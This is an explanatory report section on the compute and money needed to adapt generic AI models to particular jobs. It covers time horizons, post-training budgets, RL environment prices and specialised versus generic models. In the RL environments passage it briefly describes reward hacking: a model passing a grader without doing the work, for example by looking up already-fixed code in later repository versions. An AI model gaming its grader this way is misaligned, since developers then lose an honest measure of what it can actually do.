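*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on such a test, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

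The formula explains how training on short tasks could produce skill at long ones, but the computation required depends on how quickly errors fall as computation increases. If ten times the computation cuts errors to a tenth, the computation needed rises in proportion to task length, as in Cotra's formula. If the same increase only halves the errors, a task ten times as long needs about 2,000 times as much computation. The advantage of learning this way is that many jobs use the same steps, so the developer only has to make the improvement once.

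Sinha and colleagues tested how well models repeat a simple procedure. They gave each model a list that matched five-letter words to whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked the model to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models generally lasted longer.

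The formula assumes a constant error rate, but here the rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen proportion of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record was correct, but they also got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers suggest pre-training is responsible, because it trains a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

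Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. At 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 could do 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432, while very large models that had to answer immediately could do no more than six. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

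This is mixed evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis. Training on prediction left a weakness that only showed up over many steps, and making the network larger didn't remove it. But reducing the weakness didn't necessarily take long or expensive training. For models that didn't reason, removing the earlier turns from the record also reduced it, without further training.

### Do models have a half-life?

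In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's results, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, its success rate halves with every fixed increase in task length. Ord found that this pattern fitted METR's data well, but he didn't know whether it would fit other kinds of tasks. Under this pattern, a model that completes half of 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks, and would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

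Within individual tasks, however, failures look much less random. METR runs each model six times on every task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, a constant failure rate would give it a 40–63% chance of success per run. All six runs should then have the same result less than 7% of the time. GPT-5 actually succeeded in all six runs on about a third of these tasks and failed in all six on another third.

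The time a task takes humans isn't an even scale of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Under Ord's model, by contrast, a system with a half-life of 30 minutes would succeed at 95% of two-minute tasks but only half of 30-minute ones.

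The half-life may therefore describe the average over a mix of tasks better than it describes what goes wrong in any one of them. This affects the cost of training. A developer can reduce random slips by making the model more reliable overall. If a model fails the same task six times in a row, it more likely lacks a particular skill, and the developer may have to train it in that skill.

### How long a task can models complete?

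METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and usually an automatic check of the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The professionals have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for an established one.

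METR ran short of difficult tasks soon after it measured GPT-5 in August 2025. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported the next results in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

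Part of the difficulty was a lack of human data. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that took eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR noted that the change of tasks alone raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. It then corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

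The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's enlarged task suite gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

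METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adding much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

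### Tasks that are easy to check

Models can do far longer tasks when the work is easy to check. Redwood Research estimated in early 2026 that models' 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite. The researcher who made the estimate had expected a factor of four. On typical internal work at AI companies, the estimated horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

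Redwood Research gives two reasons for the difference. Easily checked tasks are good material for reinforcement learning, and a finished model can also check its own work while it does them. The model writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats the process, so a bad decision early on rarely ruins the project. By the per-step formula, a model that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps goes from 69 steps to 693 if it finds and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Redwood Research thinks performance drops most when models can no longer check their own work, even if developers can still score it for training.

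In its own trials, models produced what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two software projects that might take people 3 to 30 years. The code was poor, and the models sometimes stopped before finishing. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and tests don't help much with either.

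METR's latest results show a similar contrast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, however, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

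OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure these horizons, so the estimation method may explain some of the gap. But METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across valuable work, and found that scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used.

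A single time horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether a generic model can do any valuable job. A week-long programming task may require very different training from a week of deciding which research to fund.

### Longer practice or better generalisation?

Time horizons could have grown because developers trained models on longer tasks, or because models learned to apply skills from short tasks to longer ones. Only the second explanation supports the short-horizon hypothesis.

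The early growth in time horizons, the length of tasks models can do, mostly fits the idea that models generalise from short training tasks to longer ones. Time horizons were already doubling about every seven months before 2024, when pre-training on next-word prediction accounted for most of the improvement, yet the effective horizon of pre-training stayed at about one second. The gains were expensive because developers also used much more computation for each new generation of models. But they show that longer training tasks aren't the only way to get models to do longer tasks.

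The acceleration since 2024 is harder to interpret. METR suggested in 2025 that it came from developers using reinforcement learning to train models on long sequences of actions, with a score for the outcome. METR thought this might lengthen time horizons more efficiently than pre-training, but might also give a one-time boost. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. This suggests that targeted training mattered, but not that the training tasks had to be long.

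If lack of practice were the only obstacle, a large increase in reinforcement learning might have produced a sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought this possible, but reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was only somewhat faster. The doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, on the figures then available.

Knowing the length of training attempts would help to separate the two explanations, but the developers of the leading models don't generally publish it. The attempts may already be too long for Cotra's short range. An attempt of 3,072 tokens, the limit in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, would take a person about 11 minutes to read and still counts as short. An attempt of 100,000 tokens with a single score at the end would take about six hours to read, which puts it in the medium range unless the model gets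 useful feedback sooner.

Even so, training attempts are unlikely to be as long as the largest projects models now work on. Redwood Research argues that developers generally can't afford to run reinforcement learning at the scale at which customers use the models, but that skills may carry over fairly easily from smaller tasks. A developer might pay for one attempt at a project that would take a person years, but is unlikely to pay for hundreds of thousands, which training can take even on much smaller problems. At least in easily checked software work, models are probably applying skills learned on shorter tasks to longer projects, with a lot of help from tests along the way. A developer could measure how well skills carry over by training a model only on attempts of up to an hour and then giving it week-long tasks, both with and without a way to check its own work.

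## Is training for particular jobs still expensive?

In experiments, a generic model can learn one more skill for a tiny fraction of what its pre-training cost, but leading AI developers are spending more and more on teaching their models particular kinds of work. In 2022, OpenAI used about 2% as much computation for post-training as for pre-training. By late 2025, DeepSeek was using more than 10%. Developers also pay experts and specialised firms to write exercises for their models, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on these in one year.

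### Post-training's share of the computing

The 2022 figure comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on answers written by contractors, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model. For the largest version, the two steps took 1.8% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training.

DeepSeek publishes more detail, in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training and only 5,000 for post-training. The company then turned the same base model into DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the extra training at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. About two-thirds of that went into R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. By the end of 2025,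 according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. If that means 10% of the original V3 pre-training run, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or a little over half a million dollars at the same rate.

American companies publish less. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, its first reasoning model, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as being at the scale of pre-training, which would make its share of training computation far larger than DeepSeek's.

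*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a much smaller project and is one of the most detailed disclosures of 2026. It lists the GPU-hours for each stage of training an Indian model: about 35,000 for continued pre-training, 17,205 for fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Post-training compared with pre-training | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
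|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.8% | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of the largest version | The reward model, trial runs and the contractors' pay |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Training the R1 models from which V3 learned to reason |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 5.5% | R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of fine-tuning data | The base model and experiments on a smaller model |
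| Grok 4 (2025) | No percentage, but about ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3 | Reinforcement learning | Pre-training |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | More than 10% | Post-training computation, largely reinforcement learning | The staff who designed the tasks |
| Indian reasoning model (2026) | 51%, of which reinforcement learning is 2% | The fine-tuning that DeepSeek-style reports count as post-training, and the final reinforcement learning run | The original model's pre-training, tests, retries and discarded runs |

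The figure in the last row looks high because the developers started from a model that someone else had pre-trained. The figure for V3 looks low because V3 learned some of its reasoning from models in the R1 series, whose training is counted in a different budget. DeepSeek's figures still rise clearly, since R1 and V3.2 both took far more post-training than V3.

Most published figures cover only the final run, but developers usually need several attempts to get post-training right. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, gives about nine days of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter version. The developers ran each stage several times with different settings because they had less theory to guide them than in pre-training. Testing the intermediate models also took a larger share of the computing than it did in pre-training. Even with these repeated runs and tests, pre-training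 used most of the GPU-hours.

Cotra expected in 2022 that developers would train a brain-sized language model further with many orders of magnitude less data than in pre-training. DeepSeek's 10% is only one order of magnitude less computation than pre-training, but it may still involve far fewer data points. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, each of which is a data point. Suppose the company later used a tenth as much computation on reinforcement learning, with attempts that were 10,000 tokens long and received one score each. That would be enough for roughly 150 million attempts, or 100,000 times fewer data points than in pre-training. Each attempt would take 10,000 times as much computation as a pre-training token, which is consistent with Cotra's formula.

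The best share of computation for reinforcement learning may be higher than DeepSeek's. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the most efficient share rises from about 20% of total computation at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. That trend may not hold for models a thousand times larger. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls as the budget grows, and pre-training always gets the largest share.

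### Exercises, graders and experts

To train a model by reinforcement learning (RL), a developer needs an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace where the model practises tasks and a grader scores the results. For example, a vendor might build a copy of Excel, ask the model for a table of revenue by region, and compare its table with a correct one. Another might copy a Bloomberg terminal and ask for the growth rates of several companies.

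Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, but a faithful copy of a product like Slack may cost $300,000. Developers pay four or five times as much if they want to be the only customer. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, so the tasks together often cost more than the copy.

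Much of the money goes into making the grader hard to fool. If a model can earn a high score without doing the work, reinforcement learning teaches it to skip the work. One interviewee described how a model might look up later versions of a code repository, where programmers had already fixed the bug. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several buyers wanted models to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, since a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

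The largest total comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, according to which Anthropic's leaders had talked about a budget of more than $1 billion for RL environments in the next twelve months. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two companies differ in size, but environments appear to cost much less than computing.

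A task also costs money each time a developer uses it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out how much. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, and could otherwise sell those tokens for $15 per million:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the computing comes to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to spend that much on computing for a $100 task. They run Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, so the conclusion suits their business. Their estimate may also be too high. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question in one experiment, which would cut the computing for each run from $480 to $120, and the price customers pay for tokens may be well above the cost of producing them. Even so, the estimate shows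 why a developer might pay a professional for a day or two to write one good task.

### Patel's case against training skills one by one

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel notes that developers are paying a supply chain of companies to teach models to use web browsers and build financial spreadsheets. He takes this spending as a sign that models generalise poorly, since people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they may use. He argues that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they aren't, AI that can do nearly all office work is still some way off.

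Patel rejects the view that this preparation is just a step towards an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn efficiently. He argues that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill at making slides. Since developers pay for such skills anyway, he concludes that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

That conclusion is too strong, because the spending also makes sense on other assumptions. Even if a developer expects models to learn office software by themselves in three years, training one to use it now may be worthwhile if customers will pay for it. A company may also lose customers if a rival's model handles spreadsheets better this year. The budgets show that developers think pre-training leaves valuable skills missing and that filling the gaps is worth the money, but they show much less about what developers expect in the long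 run.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner where a biologist told him that part of her work is looking at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there replied that this was a standard image-recognition problem and would be easy to train for. Patel agrees, but points out that other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that the biologist does many other small tasks specific to her workplace. She is valuable partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

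Suppose a biologist's job includes 100 such skills, and a model needs only 50 exercises for each. At an industry price of $200 per exercise, training the model for a single laboratory would cost $1 million. A developer can't spread that cost over thousands of customers, because the exercises may be of little use to anyone else.

Patel accepts that it makes sense to train common skills, such as using a browser, once and share them across every copy of a model. His objection is about knowledge that only one employer needs. A model might also learn such knowledge on the job, without training exercises, but that is a separate ability that cheap fine-tuning doesn't supply.

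### How much can a model learn from one score?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord examines the cost of training by estimating how much information a model receives for each token it processes. He measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, the model is shown the right answer after every prediction. Each token is one of about 100,000 possibilities, so it can carry at most about 16 bits. But a partly trained model can already guess a lot from the context, so for most of pre-training each token provides only about 3 bits of new information. As a rough check, Ord takes GPT-4 to have about 10¹² parameters, able to hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and 10¹³ tokens of training data. Dividing the bits by the tokens also gives about 3 bits per token.

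Reinforcement learning with a single pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. The table applies Ord's figures to a million tokens of training.

| Kind of training | Most information from a million tokens | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting each token | 3,000,000 bits | Same |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens, one score each | 100 bits | 30,000 times less |
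| Attempts of 100,000 tokens, one score each | 10 bits | 300,000 times less |
| One attempt of a million tokens, one score | 1 bit | 3 million times less |

These are upper limits, and a score delivers a whole bit only when the model passes half the time. If it passes with probability p, the average information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 2% pass rate, near the lowest that buyers of RL environments accept, each attempt gives the model 0.14 bits of information, so it needs about seven attempts per bit. If each attempt uses a million tokens, at the price of $15 per million in Mechanize's example, one bit costs about $106.

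This is Cotra's horizon problem, expressed as information per FLOP. If an attempt gets only one score, at the end, making it ten times as long cuts the information per FLOP to a tenth. The compute needed to learn a job therefore depends on both how many bits the model still needs and how much compute each bit takes. Someone who accepts the short-horizon hypothesis can agree with every number in the table and still expect adaptation to take little compute, because they think pre-training has already supplied almost all the bits.

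Experiments with small changes to a network make this plausible for some skills. Morris and colleagues improved a model's school mathematics by training 26 bytes of parameters, which would cost about $22,000 at $106 per bit. Training never uses its feedback that efficiently, but the calculation shows that a low rate of information needn't be an obstacle when the model can already almost do the task.

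Cost becomes a serious obstacle when the model is far from being able to do the task. On Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, the breakthrough came after about 350,000 attempts. If each had taken a million tokens, those attempts would have cost over $5 million at the same price, for one family of puzzles.

Ord lists reasons for caution. A model may learn much less than the maximum from either kind of training. Much of the information in ordinary text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a careless online comment, whereas knowing whether a task succeeded almost always helps. A developer can also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

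Once one model has learned a skill, other models can acquire it more cheaply. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for V3.2 in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used their answers as training data for the final model. This brought the final model's performance close to the specialists', and further reinforcement learning removed the remaining difference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer method called on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' next-token predictions, which provide feedback on every token. The specialists still have to learn from scarce scores, but later models don't have to repeat that process.

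Ord worries mainly about how broadly training improves a model's abilities. Pre-training on internet text gave GPT-3 thousands of abilities that its developers hadn't specifically trained it for. DeepMind's game-playing agents, which learned by reinforcement learning, became superhuman at one game and usually got no better at others. Ord expects newer models to be more like the game-playing agents, with large gains in the areas that developers train for and smaller ones elsewhere. If he is right, developers will have to keep paying to train models for each new kind of work.

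### Can reinforcement learning generalise too?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, disagree. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* compares present-day reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned a model separately for each task. Those models often failed outside their own task. GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning because its pre-training was so broad. The founders likewise expect reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments to produce a model that adapts quickly to tasks it has never practised.

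They use DeepSeek-R1 to estimate how much practice is needed. It trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. By their figures, the training used 6 × 10²³ FLOP. To use a thousand times as much compute, roughly what it took to pre-train a leading model in 2025, a developer would need about 6,000 years of tasks, which they round up to 10,000.

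The true amount may be larger. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pre-training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training R1 took 5.5% as many GPU-hours. At the same speed, that is about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of Mechanize's figure. If R1's six years of problems took only that much computation, a developer would need about 20,000 years of problems to use up the larger budget.

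Writing the tasks for even 10,000 years of practice by hand would be expensive. If each task takes a person eight hours to complete, that is about 11 million tasks, or $22 billion at $2,000 each. Barnett and colleagues want to avoid most of this cost through "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification and its version is checked against the original. They accept that this would cover only part of the economy, and they doubt that it would teach a model to manage people or plan well outside software. They also sell training environments, so they have a financial interest in the idea that developers need far more of them.

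DeepSeek has tested a small version of the broader claim. It used a model to create 1,827 simulated environments, each with its own data, tools and automatic check. One task was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and to keep to a budget that depended on the choice of hotel. Finding a good plan is hard, but a short program can check whether a plan meets every condition. The environments contained 4,417 tasks, and DeepSeek's model solved each one at least once in 100 attempts.

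DeepSeek then trained a model by reinforcement learning on these tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of using software tools, including one on customer service. A different model trained only on programming and web search did not improve on them. These results give some support to both sides. Training on programming and search did not carry over to a related kind of work, as Patel would expect, but training on a wide variety of artificial tasks carried over to tools the model had never seen. However, the outside tests involved short tasks with clear rules, so success on them is weak evidence about running a laboratory or a building site.

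Constructing tasks automatically also makes them cheaper. DeepSeek's tasks were far from trivial, since the version of its model that generated them solved only 12% of a sample at the first attempt, and the best model from another company solved 62%. But the method depends on a program that can recognise a right answer, so it doesn't help with work whose quality even experts find hard to judge.

### Are the returns predictable?

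A developer can plan for a large training bill more easily if it knows what the money will buy. For pre-training, scaling laws provide good forecasts. Khatri and colleagues looked for something similar in reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, and set aside 1,000 problems for testing. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

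R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the computation spent so far. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a developer gets 75% of the possible gain at three times C_mid, 90% at nine times and 99% at 99 times.

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run and predicted the second half accurately. Other training methods had lower ceilings than their combination of methods, ScaleRL, and some that looked better at first fell behind later. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

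The study gives developers a good reason to spend more on a skill they have already chosen to train. It gives less support to the idea of cheap adaptation, because the curve predicts falling returns as reliably as it predicts gains. The curve also describes performance on problems of the same kind as the training data. The trained models did improve on AIME, but that is another mathematics test, and the curve can't be used to estimate how much mathematics training would help a model with accounting.

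Later work has found that the forecasts are reliable only over a short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. In mathematics, they gave reliable predictions up to about twice the computation already used, but predictions for programming and planning varied more. Since one curve has a ceiling and the other doesn't, a good fit on past data doesn't show whether a ceiling is near.

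Evidence from leading models is harder to interpret. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses published results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model write 100 times as much when it answers. Ord thinks such increases were practical only because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

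OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can pay for one generic model and then improve it repeatedly through post-training alone. According to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. However, ryan_greenblatt suggested in 2025 that returns might diminish when developers keep training the same base model.

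### A high total or a high cost per job?

Spending $5 billion on post-training could be evidence for or against the short-horizon hypothesis, depending on how many jobs the model was trained for. It would support the hypothesis if the training covered 1,000 occupations, at an average of $5 million each, but count against it if the training covered only programming.

According to the hypothesis, training a generic model for any one job adds little expense. Cotra wrote that learning to predict might account for almost all of the expense of training a given valuable skill. Many small expenses can still add up to a very large total, but that would not necessarily refute the hypothesis as a forecast of the computing needed for a transformative model. If all post-training together used as much computing as pre-training, the estimate would only double, and it is already uncertain by several orders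 of magnitude. But if each occupation needed as much computing as pre-training, the central idea of a generic model that developers can adapt cheaply would be wrong.

Developers don't usually publish their spending by occupation, but DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate. If DeepSeek used close to 10% as much computation on V3.2 as on pre-training V3, and divided it evenly among the six specialized areas, each area took less than 2% of the pre-training amount, or around $90,000 of computing. These areas are broader than most jobs, but the estimate excludes salaries and failed experiments.

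Training a narrow skill can be even cheaper. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several small projects that improved mathematical reasoning, including about $4,500 for DeepScaleR. Its developers began with a small model that had already learned from about 800,000 worked examples, most of them produced by DeepSeek's R1. The project cost so little because DeepSeek had already paid for the difficult part and published the results.

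Market prices give a higher estimate for office work. Suppose a developer buys five good copies of office programs at $300,000 each and 1,000 tasks at $2,000 each, then spends $2,400 per task on computing, for a total of $5.9 million. That is $59 per worker in an occupation with 100,000 workers, which is trivial compared with a salary, but $11,800 per worker in an occupation with only 500.

The standard list of occupations in the United States has 867 entries. At $5.9 million each, training for all of them would cost about $5 billion, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026. That estimate assumes 1,000 tasks per occupation, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. DeepSeek used nearly 25,000 for programming alone. Using that many for every occupation would cost about $110 million per occupation and $95 billion in all. Each occupation would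 still cost less than 1% of OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing.

These estimates are probably too low for the jobs that matter most to the dispute, because they use prices for work, such as Excel exercises, that vendors already know how to simulate and grade. A vendor can copy a spreadsheet program and check a table in seconds. To train a model to manage construction projects, it would have to simulate subcontractors, weather, planning officials and a client who keeps changing the brief, and then work out whether a decision in the first month caused a delay in the tenth.

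## Do specialised models do real jobs better than generic ones?

If a generic model already does a job well, nobody has to pay to train one for it. In recent comparisons, small specialised models often beat generic ones on narrow, repetitive tasks, especially on price, but a newer generic model can quickly outperform a specialised model that took a lot of work to build. In one large test, generic models now match or beat professionals on most of the office tasks. In another, the best model as of July 2026 completed only about one in six freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

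A specialised model that beats the generic one would still support the short-horizon hypothesis if it was made by cheaply fine-tuning a generic model. A job whose only good model had needed long, expensive training of its own would count against the hypothesis.

### Finance and medicine

In an early attempt at specialisation, the financial data company Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture that was about half financial text (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). This took more than half as much computation as training GPT-3. The model was much better at financial tasks than existing models of a similar size.

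OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) found that GPT-4 did better than Bloomberg's model at several of the same tasks, such as judging the tone of financial news, although OpenAI hadn't built it for finance. Models fine-tuned for a single task still beat GPT-4 on some other tasks. The comparison shows how soon a generic model can overtake an expensive specialised one, but GPT-4 was also a much larger investment, so the financial text may still have helped Bloomberg's model.

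Google's Med-PaLM 2, a generic model fine-tuned for medicine, lost its lead in a similar way. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers improved GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions without training it further. For each question, they showed GPT-4 similar questions with its own worked answers, then asked it several times with the answer choices in different orders and used its most common answer. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

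A fairer test of medical training compares a model with a medically trained version of itself. *MedMeta* (2026) did this with Google's Gemma and MedGemma. The task was to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. MedGemma did better when both models relied on memory. When both could consult source documents, neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference.

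Medical training can even make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. Further training on German medical text worked better. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that it made a 7-billion-parameter model about 3.5 times as likely to beat a general 24-billion-parameter model, though the adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. Specialised training may help most where the generic model has seen little relevant text, but three experiments with different models and tasks can't establish that.

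### A contest where the generic model caught up

OpenAI tested specialisation more directly at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, with easier subtasks that earn partial credit. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. For the 2024 contest, OpenAI gave its reasoning model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming and called the result o1-ioi.

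Its engineers also designed an elaborate procedure for choosing which programs to submit, described in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They split each problem into subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs on them. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. It submitted programs from the best groups, taking the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest.

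With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points and finished in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, and it scored 395.64, well above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 was given each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that it had produced with the most reasoning. o3 didn't need the elaborate selection procedure, partly because it had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of its faster one.

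Ratings on the contest website Codeforces separate the effects of training and strategy.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, after extra training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 |
| o3, with no hand-built strategy | 2724 |

The extra training added only 134 points, and the hand-built strategy added another 407. o3 beat the specialised system by 510 points, but not through pre-training alone. OpenAI had also given it far more reinforcement learning than o1, and programming was probably a large part of that. OpenAI could, however, spread the cost of this training over everything o3 does.

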